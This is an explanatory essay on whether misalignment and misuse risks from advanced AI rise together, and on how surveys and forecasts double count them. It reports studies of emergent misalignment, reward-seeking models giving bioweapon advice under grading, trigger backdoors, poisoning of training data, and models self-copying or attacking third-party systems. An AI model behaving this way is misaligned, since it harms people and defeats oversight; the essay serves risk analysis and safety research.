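In a strict dilemma, every AGI would be either misaligned and likely to take over, or aligned and likely to cause a misuse catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give reasons to doubt both halves.

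A misaligned system might not seek much power. Its goals might be limited in time and space ("have fun tonight" rather than "maximize pleasure"), or it might act on a collection of habits that each apply only in certain situations. Some researchers don't find this very reassuring, because they expect an AGI to be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. Even a system that acts on habits could learn to seek power habitually. But some misaligned systems could be much less dangerous than others.

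Alignment doesn't necessarily make misuse likely either, because that depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it gave weight to the interests of every being that matters morally, its operators would have no excluded group to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not obedient enough to serve a tyrant. It could also be obedient enough to enable a disaster and still misaligned enough to take over later.

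Whether alignment work increases misuse is therefore an empirical question, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the relationship a tradeoff. They think the tradeoff looks worse in practice than in theory, because even if a company aligned its AI with everybody's interests, someone else could retrain it to serve only their own. They call this conclusion speculative and don't think it is enough reason to give up on alignment.

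Whether the two risks rise and fall together also depends on the kind of alignment, since AI that reliably refused to help with coups would reduce both. Forecasters who expect a negative correlation should specify which kind of alignment they expect researchers to achieve.

### Causes that feed both risks

Haste is the most obvious shared cause. A company that skips a month of testing before a release may miss both a hidden goal in its model and an easy way for users to get around the model's restrictions. In the race models, fear of a rival reduces safety work, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect weaker competition to improve the management of both risks.

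Secrecy also raises both risks. If only a few people know how capable a system is, fewer people can notice that it is misaligned or object when its owner plans to misuse it. Weak security lets criminals steal a model and may also let a misaligned model copy itself to computers outside the company. Weak oversight lets both dishonest employees and dishonest models act unchecked.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that security and alignment can be closely connected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the attack primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better isolation might have contained these models, and it might also stop someone from using a model for an attack.

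One mistake in training can also make a model dangerous in both ways. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report another result from Anthropic's experiment with training environments that rewarded cheating. The model that attacked other organisations' systems in simulations also gave advice on building biological weapons when it predicted that this would get a good grade from the program or person assessing it.

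A malicious user might exploit such a model by presenting a request as a graded task. But Qi and colleagues found the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high score, so ordinary tests could miss both dangers. However, giving dangerous advice in a test falls far short of causing a catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the risk of misuse depends more on social conditions than the risk of a sudden AI takeover does. A state can watch criminals, restrict their access to AI and arrest them, but nobody could restrain a sufficiently powerful misaligned system after its release. Good oversight can prevent that release, so the difference is mainly in how late a society can still act. If AI takes control gradually, people have more opportunities to respond.

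### Safeguards that work against both

Many safeguards reduce both risks. Ngo argued this for technical work such as monitoring, and Davidson argues it for measures against coups. An audit for an AI's secret loyalty to a chief executive may also reveal goals that nobody intended. Davidson also recommends openness about what AI can do, monitoring of AI systems for suspicious activity, and security that prevents employees from tampering with training. All of these would hinder a misaligned AI as well as someone plotting a coup.

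Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give further examples, which they call uniform improvements. These include outside risk assessments before a release, clear liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They argue that if we expect such a measure to reduce one risk, we have no clear reason to expect it to increase the other. They see this as a reason to put more weight on governance than on narrow technical fixes.

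Shared safeguards make the two risks rise and fall together only if it is uncertain whether companies and governments will put them in place. If every company were certain to adopt the same audits, both risks would be lower, but the audits would not make the risks correlated.

Some policies can reduce one risk while increasing the other. For example, openly releasing a powerful model's weights makes misuse and careless deployment easier, but it also helps independent researchers study alignment and may keep a small group from monopolising the technology. Ngo hopes that people who mainly fear small groups and people who mainly fear large ones won't split into two camps over such policies.

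Responding to one risk can also increase the other. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's report imagined that leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup might put their allies in charge of AI companies or speed up the race with China. Finnveden thought that measures against coups would vary greatly in their effect on the risk of AI takeover. He welcomed the prospect of governments demanding more alignment audits to protect themselves from plotters, but expected that other measures could make an AI takeover more likely.

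### When training for a narrow harm spreads

Misuse might also create misalignment directly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code in response to similar requests more than 80% of the time.

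The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

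Attempts to turn a model to harmful ends do not always have this effect, which weakens the link between misuse and misalignment. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests, and these models complied without becoming broadly misaligned. A criminal who only wants to remove a model's refusals can apparently do so and still have a model that obeys. By contrast, the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

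Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the examples seem to imply. An assistant seems malicious if it secretly harms the user with insecure code, but helpful if the user asked for that code. If they are right, someone could train a model to produce dangerous material on request without making it broadly misaligned.

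Later research found the effect with many other kinds of training data.

- *Risky financial advice:* In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this training raised the misaligned answers of the open model Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty brought the figure down to between 21% and 24%.
- *Cheating on tasks:* *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication, with four or five training runs in each setting. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other ways. The increase was smaller when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, which fits the idea that apparent intent matters.
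- *Harmless falsehoods:* Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In mathematics, its misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

The work on falsehoods suggests that misalignment can spread without any malicious purpose. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained the model to assert single false facts about current events. It became most misaligned when its internal activity still represented the true fact while it stated the false one. For 11 of 12 facts, it became less misaligned when the same falsehood was part of a coherent story. Two automatic filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A company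 that updates its model carelessly might therefore misalign it without noticing, and a saboteur might do so deliberately with data that looks innocent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for the spread. The experimenters found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training shared a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity, which existed before any of that training. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. The experiment also supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's concern about representation engineering, because people can use the same knowledge to repair a model or corrupt it.

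The size of the effect varies greatly from model to model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

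After training on insecure code, the material that started this research, these models gave an average of 0% misaligned answers on the original eight questions. But the training increased discrimination, which scored 0.18 on the wider test. A study that relies on the eight questions can therefore miss a change in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found the smallest increases in responses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where no model's average score exceeded 0.176. A model can become deceptive in this way without becoming much more willing to help with the worst kinds of misuse.

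Emergent misalignment is mostly a disadvantage for a person who trains a model to do harm, since the model may also act against that person. If it does, and a catastrophe follows, the result is a mixed case. Betley and colleagues mention another route, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in somebody else's training data. They also showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a message contains a particular trigger, which would help an attacker avoid detection. These mechanisms favour a positive correlation between the two risks, but the experiments measure answers to test questions, so a forecaster can't use them to work out how much to add to the chance of both catastrophes.

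### An example with four worlds

The arguments for a positive and a negative correlation can both be right. Suppose alignment may be hard or easy, and governance (the rules, security and oversight around AI) may be weak or strong. The next table gives invented risks for the four possible worlds, all equally likely. Within each world, the two catastrophes are independent, and neither prevents the other.

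| World | Misalignment catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, weak governance | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Hard alignment, strong governance | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Easy alignment, weak governance | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Easy alignment, strong governance | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Average | 13.75% | 11.75% | 1.36% |

If the two risks were independent overall, the chance of both would be 13.75% of 11.75%, or 1.62%. The actual chance is 1.36%, so the two risks are negatively correlated.

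Now suppose we learn that alignment is hard. The average risks become 25% and 6%, which would give a 1.5% chance of both if they were independent. The actual chance is 2.1%, so the correlation is positive. It is also positive if we learn that alignment is easy, since the chance of both is then 0.63%, compared with 0.44% under independence.

Once we know how hard alignment is, only governance remains uncertain, and the two risks rise and fall together because strong governance lowers both. When we don't know, the risks also depend on alignment difficulty, which moves them in opposite directions. Going from hard to easy alignment lowers the average misalignment risk from 25% to 2.5% and raises the average misuse risk from 6% to 17.5%. Compared with treating the risks as independent, uncertainty about governance adds 0.39 percentage points to the chance that both occur, and uncertainty about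 alignment subtracts 0.65, so overall the risks tend to move in opposite directions. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

The correlation makes little difference to the total in this example. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 24.1%, and it would be 23.9% if the risks were independent. A forecaster who only wants the total could reasonably focus on improving the two separate estimates rather than the correlation.

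Alignment research can reduce the overall chance of catastrophe even when the two risks are negatively correlated. In this example, if governance is weak, changing alignment from hard to easy triples the misuse risk but lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 46% to about 33%. If governance is strong, that chance falls from about 12% to 6%. Strengthening governance lowers it more, from 46% to about 12% if alignment is hard and from about 33% to 6% if alignment is easy. These results depend on the invented numbers. If easy alignment raised the misuse risk under weak governance to 50% instead of 30%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 52%, which is worse than the 46% with hard alignment.

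### What evidence would settle the sign

The most useful evidence would show how much obedient AI increases misuse. In the example, if easy alignment multiplied the misuse risk by the same factor under weak and strong governance, the overall correlation between the two risks would be negative for factors above about 2.1 and positive for lower ones. Researchers could ask testers to play attackers, give them equally capable models that differ in how reliably they follow instructions, and measure how far each group gets. They would need to test both short tasks and long plans, because a biological attack may require a much less obedient AI than a coup would.

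Evidence about the difficulty of alignment could also change the sign of the correlation. If strong and weak governance remain equally likely, the correlation in the table is negative only when the probability that alignment is hard is between about 10% and 74%. Outside that range, the forecaster is sure enough about alignment that his uncertainty about governance matters more. Two people who agree on every number in the four worlds can therefore disagree about the sign if one thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and the other thinks there is a 90% chance.

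The correlation also depends on whether hard alignment tends to come with weak or strong governance. Frightening incidents might lead governments to act, which would make strong governance more likely in worlds where alignment is hard and push the correlation further below zero. Alternatively, a careless society might neglect both alignment research and oversight. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard and governance weak, a 40% chance that alignment is easy and governance strong, and a 10% chance of each of the other two worlds. The chance of both catastrophes is then 1.76%, compared with 1.64% under independence, so the correlation becomes positive. Researchers could investigate which pattern is more realistic by checking whether the companies or countries with the most misalignment incidents also have the weakest security and oversight.

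Finally, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely mixed cases are. The table leaves them out by treating the two catastrophes as independent within each world. If mixed cases raised the chance of both catastrophes in the world with hard alignment and weak governance from 4% to a little over 5%, without changing the overall chance of either one, the negative correlation across the whole example would disappear.

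## Checking published estimates for double counting

Published estimates rarely give a separate figure for mixed cases. Before adding or comparing estimates, a reader has to go back to the questions the forecasters answered and make five checks.

1. What event is it? Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.
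2. By what date?
3. Conditional on what? Some figures assume that a catastrophe has happened, that AI has reached a certain level, or that nobody restrains the companies.
4. Do the classes exclude each other? If they don't, their figures can include the same catastrophe.
5. Where do mixed cases go? The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary counts reckless deployment as misuse, for example, while estimates of AI takeover usually include it if AI ends up in control.

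The first two checks can matter most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30%, which is 250 times as high, and the concerned group's was 40%. By comparison, counting the overlap between two risks twice can at most double the total.

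Double counting is ruled out if the classes can't overlap. It is possible if they can overlap and nobody recorded how respondents treated cases that fit more than one class. It is confirmed if the published definitions or figures put the same case in two classes and someone then adds the estimates for those classes.

### A survey of AI safety researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. They could also choose "other scenarios".

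| Scenario | What happens | What the definition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Nothing |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people die out or lose all control of the future | Nothing |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some control of the future | The first two scenarios |
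| War | AI helps to cause or worsen a war, and people's deliberate actions are the immediate cause of the catastrophe | Nothing |
| Misuse | Somebody intentionally misuses AI | Wars that would not have happened without advances in AI |

The event covers any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and his colleagues replied that they meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents might not have realised this.

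The survey set no date, and its figures are shares of AI catastrophes, not probabilities that one will happen. If someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, a 12% share for misuse means a 1.2% risk of a catastrophe from misuse.

Excluding war from misuse prevents one kind of double counting, but other categories still overlap. If a would-be dictator's AI takes over, the case fits both "misuse" and "superintelligence". If a military AI escapes its generals' control, the case fits both "war" and "superintelligence". Clarke and his colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios might not exclude each other. A respondent who divided 100% among the six options would have counted each such case only once, though two respondents could have classified the same case differently.

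The average answers, which provide a rough check, were between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", for a total between 100% and 115%. Any excess over 100% could be double counting, but it could also come from missing answers, since respondents were supposed to skip scenarios they had considered for less than an hour. Any double counting between misuse and the takeover scenarios can't be larger than the misuse class itself, which averaged at most 18%.

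### Why the medians don't add up

The survey's medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". They add up to between 70% and 82.5%. The total can fall short of 100% even if the respondents left nothing out, because a median is the middle answer to one question, and the middle answers to different questions can come from different people. The following example shows this with three invented respondents and three scenarios.

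| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Third respondent | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The three medians add up to 30%, although each respondent's answers total 100%. Medians can also total more than 100%. If three respondents answered 50%, 50% and 0%; 50%, 0% and 50%; and 0%, 50% and 50%, each scenario would have a median of 50%, and the medians would total 150%. The sum of the medians therefore can't show whether anyone has counted a case twice.

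The real respondents disagreed in much the same way, and for every scenario at least one of them answered 70% or more. Clarke and his colleagues added each person's answers for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, and the median of those totals was 50%. Adding the three separate medians gives only 30% to 37.5%. Anyone who compared that sum with the median for misuse would underestimate how much the respondents worried about misalignment.

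### Estimates designed to be added

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published estimates in a form that avoids double counting. He warned that they were only best guesses and changed from day to day, so they are useful here as an example of how to present a forecast.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Additional extinction risk, without a takeover | 9% |
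| Some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Each line adds only what the lines above it leave out, so nothing is counted twice. Christiano also put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, of which 11 points came from AI takeovers. Someone who added this 20% to the 22% for takeover would get 42% and count those 11 points twice. The correct total is 31%, the sum of the first two lines.

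The 22% for takeover includes mixed cases in which AI systems end up governing the world without sharing people's values, such as when a dictator loses control of his AI. There is no separate figure for misuse. Subtracting takeover from the total leaves 24%, but that includes "driving ourselves crazy" and making unwise commitments, and it leaves out any misuse that led to a takeover.

The 11% estimate for deaths covers ten years, while the 22% estimate for takeover has no explicit deadline. Christiano said in the discussion that he expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within those ten years, so the difference is small.

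One commenter estimated a 24% chance of takeover, a 31% chance of doom, a 36% chance that things would be fine and a 33% chance of something that fitted none of these categories. These total 124% because doom includes takeover. The commenter seems to have set aside the unclassifiable 33%, assigned a tenth of the remainder to misuse (about 7 points), and then assigned 40% of what was left to takeover (about 24 points). Removing misuse first keeps the two risks from overlapping, so the 31% doesn't count anything twice.

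### When a catastrophe counts as caused by AI

A forecasting question about AI catastrophes needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused one. Often the wording doesn't make clear whether the AI has to act against people's wishes or whether a catastrophe also counts when people use AI to cause it.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the AI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2022. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for early events that would change forecasters' estimates of extinction from AI. The forecasting website Metaculus has a series of questions about global catastrophes, including Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). A much smaller prediction market has the title *Before what year will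 a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*

The table applies each wording to two cases. In the first, terrorists release a virus that an obedient AI designed. In the second, a company releases an AI that it knows may be misaligned, and the AI causes a disaster.

| Question | Wording | The terrorists' virus | The reckless release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" | Unclear, since both AI and the terrorists contributed | Counts |
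| McCaslin and colleagues | "with AI being a proximate cause of such reduction" | Arguably counts, since "a" cause leaves room for others | Counts |
| Metaculus | "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" | Probably doesn't count, since the AI worked as its users wanted | Counts |
| Rogue AI market | "Incidents where operators were aware of the risks but ignored them do not count" | Doesn't count, since the operators expected the harm | Doesn't count |

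Only the last of these wordings deals directly with what the operators knew. The market has few traders, so its prices are weak evidence. But under its rule, adding the market's forecast to an estimate of deliberate misuse would leave out reckless releases, because neither figure counts them.

Studies also use "proximate" in different ways. Clarke and his colleagues used it for wars in which people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause, even if AI had helped bring the war about. AI can be a proximate cause alongside people in the question from McCaslin and colleagues. The same war could therefore count under "war" in the first study and as extinction from AI in the second.

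Questions about extinction or mass death also leave out most human takeovers, since a dictator can take over the world without killing many people. A low forecast for extinction therefore doesn't show that the forecaster thinks misuse is unlikely. Josh Rosenberg, who worked on the collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, said in an online discussion that the team had wanted a broader definition of existential catastrophe but struggled to write satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia".

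#### The Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's forecasters estimated several risks separately and also gave an independent estimate of the total. These are the superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% |
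| Non-human causes, asked as a separate category | 0.05% |
| Sum of these medians | 7.98% |
| Total, asked independently | 9.05% |

The separate estimates add up to less than the total, so they show no sign of double counting, but because they are medians, they can't rule it out. The AI and engineered pathogen figures might both include an AI-designed virus, with an overlap of at most 0.8 percentage points. A nuclear war that AI started could also be in two figures, with an overlap of at most 2.13 points.

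The disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters is larger than either possible overlap. The median AI expert gave AI catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, almost six times the superforecasters' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far gives no clear reason to prefer either estimate.

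A follow-up survey illustrates the third check. The superforecasters who answered it had earlier given AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%. Their median rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, but the follow-up question was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. The whole group of superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. The apparent fourfold rise in AI risk may therefore partly reflect the change of question.

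McCaslin and colleagues found that conditional questions could cause a different problem. Some of the forecasters' answers implied that extinction caused by AI was less likely than that extinction and a particular warning sign together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives extinction a 1% chance, the warning sign a 50% chance, and extinction a 3% chance if the sign appears. The chance of both is 1.5%, which is impossible because it exceeds the 1% chance of extinction. The same mistake could make the estimate for a mixed class higher than the estimate for the broader risk that includes it.

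#### Metaculus's catastrophe series

Going by its title, the Metaculus question is about what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In one undated snapshot of the series, the forecasts were 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 21% for "other", 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 105%, even without biotechnology. If the causes are mutually exclusive, at least one forecast is too high. The snapshot doesn't show why, but it could be because different people answer different questions, or because some of them may have counted a catastrophe with two causes under both.

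*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' creator, gives unconditional figures from September 2023. The risk of a catastrophe by 2100 was 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war and 1.52% for biotechnology. The catastrophe figures, including those in the other rows, add up to 12.7%. A commenter noted that the questions were about any catastrophe by 2100, not just the first, so a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both count. The same future could therefore be included in two figures even if every event were labelled correctly.

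If the risks were independent, as the post assumes for its total, the correct total would be 12.2%, so simple addition would overstate it by only half a point. The overlap between AI and biotechnology could be larger, up to 1.52 points, if the same people believed that AI would help create a pandemic.

The post gives the total as about 17% and the total risk of near-extinction as about 1.9%. Neither figure fits its table. The first is higher than the sum of the separate risks, and the second is lower than the 3.39% for AI alone. The totals may be left over from an earlier version, since the forecast for near-extinction from AI was only 1.56% in June 2022. A reader can catch errors like these without knowing anything about the overlap.

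### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The clearest overlap is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), which reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm.

According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing such a catastrophe if companies continued on their current course. That class includes weapons development, cyberattacks and misalignment. Another class also covers cyberattacks and the development or use of weapons, so the same AI-enabled attack could count under both.

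"Dangerous capabilities" also covers more than misalignment. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* wrote under that heading that "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains" even with safety measures. The definitions therefore overlap, and adding the two classes would count some cases twice. The duplicated part can't exceed 21.5 points, but we can't tell how much smaller it is without a separate figure for the shared cases.

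*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also states in its highlights that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those 18 figures total at least 180%, so they can't describe mutually exclusive outcomes, and their sum can't be the chance of a catastrophe. They could still all be correct, because the world can suffer several $100 billion losses in five years. If the figures are averages, their sum is the expected number of risk areas with a catastrophe, which would be at least 1.8.

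*AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 33% of the American national security professionals surveyed expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. It also reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths. Both percentages are shares of respondents, so adding them would not give a probability. The events can also overlap, because an AI beyond human control could kill 10 million people. Combining the answers could therefore count the same event twice, but these figures don't show how much double counting would result.

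*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses a question that Katja Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers in 2023, about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because "advances" can include better tools for terrorists, this wording seems to cover misuse, misalignment and mixed cases together. Each answer therefore counts no case twice, as long as the respondent thought of it as a single total. A reader who added a separate misuse estimate to that answer could count all of that estimate twice.

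The median answer among the AI researchers was 5%. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about AI extinction. Among the 89 people they matched across the two surveys, the median was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range afterwards. But Kestin and Soares had added an assumption that outside intervention would leave AI companies largely unimpeded, and their respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The difference from the AI researchers therefore doesn't measure how much regulation would help.

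Grace and colleagues also asked a version of the question only about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control is one way for AI advances to cause disaster, so a consistent person couldn't think it more likely than the broader event. The narrower question can still have a higher median if different people answer it or its wording brings a vivid scenario to mind. But someone who tried to find the risk of misuse by subtracting this 10% from the broader question's median of 5% would get minus 5%.

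More careful wording can't remove every disagreement about causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters found it hard to imagine any route to catastrophe that didn't involve AI. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial even without AI. On the first view, nearly all the risk from nuclear war or pandemics could also count as AI risk. Adding the first group's AI estimate to the second group's nuclear estimate could therefore count nearly all the nuclear risk twice.

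### Whether survival stories avoid the problem

A forecaster can estimate the chance that every route to safety fails, instead of adding up the probabilities of different routes to disaster. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI.

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
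- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They estimate the chance that the first story fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Multiplying the four chances gives the probability of doom. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%. If the chances of success are instead 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the list, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

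This method avoids counting the same survival twice. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a person stranded on an island, where two companies might each send a boat. If both boats come, either company could claim the rescue. But when calculating the overall chance of survival, the only thing that matters about the second company is how likely it is to send a boat if the first does not.

Disasters involving misuse are harder to classify by cause. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau strictly, as AI being too weak for terrorists to use it to destroy humanity or for a misaligned system to do so. In a footnote, they allow that a disaster might have a cause other than AI if AI only slightly strengthened an already powerful terrorist group. They suggest subtracting non-AI disasters from the total, but the forecaster first has to decide whether the terrorists' attack is one of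 them. If the forecaster keeps the attack in the AI total and also includes it in a separate terrorism estimate, adding the two estimates counts it twice.

The method can also miss misuse. Suppose a forecaster takes "alignment" to mean obedience and gives it a 50% chance, but a fifth (an invented figure) of the worlds with obedient AI end in a misuse disaster unless oversight prevents it. Alignment then prevents disaster only 40% of the time. With the other chances still at 50%, the probability of doom is 7.5% instead of 6.25%.

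Leonard Dung, who co-wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, argued in a reply that the method tends to overestimate risk because forecasters may overlook ways to survive. Dung's example is a world with many powerful, misaligned AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues classify such a stalemate as an extreme case of oversight. Dung answers that an estimate accounts for it only if forecasters thought of it when they chose their numbers. If they didn't, and a stalemate would save humanity in half of the remaining cases, a 6.25% risk should be about 3.1%.

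Cappelen and colleagues conclude from moderate estimates of the four stories that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". If Dung is right, their method supports an upper limit, not a minimum. He thinks arguments for particular disasters give only a lower limit on the total risk, because arguments about misalignment leave out misuse and vice versa. A catch-all category for forgotten stories doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters have little basis for estimating scenarios they haven't imagined. This is also a reason to be cautious about the 20% median for "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey.

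These limits are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. An argument about misalignment that exaggerates the chance of each step can produce a figure above the true total, even though it ignores misuse. Dung's proposal is still useful as a test, because if the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

The mistake may be double counting. Dung specifies that the disaster stories, like the survival stories, have to be conditional on one another before anyone adds their probabilities. The invented risks used earlier were 14% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, with 4% in both. Adding 14% and 10% gives 24%, which conflicts with the 21.6% from the survival stories. But if misalignment causes no catastrophe, which has an 86% chance, misuse causes one about 7% of the time. This adds 6 points to the 14, for a total of 20%, and the conflict disappears.
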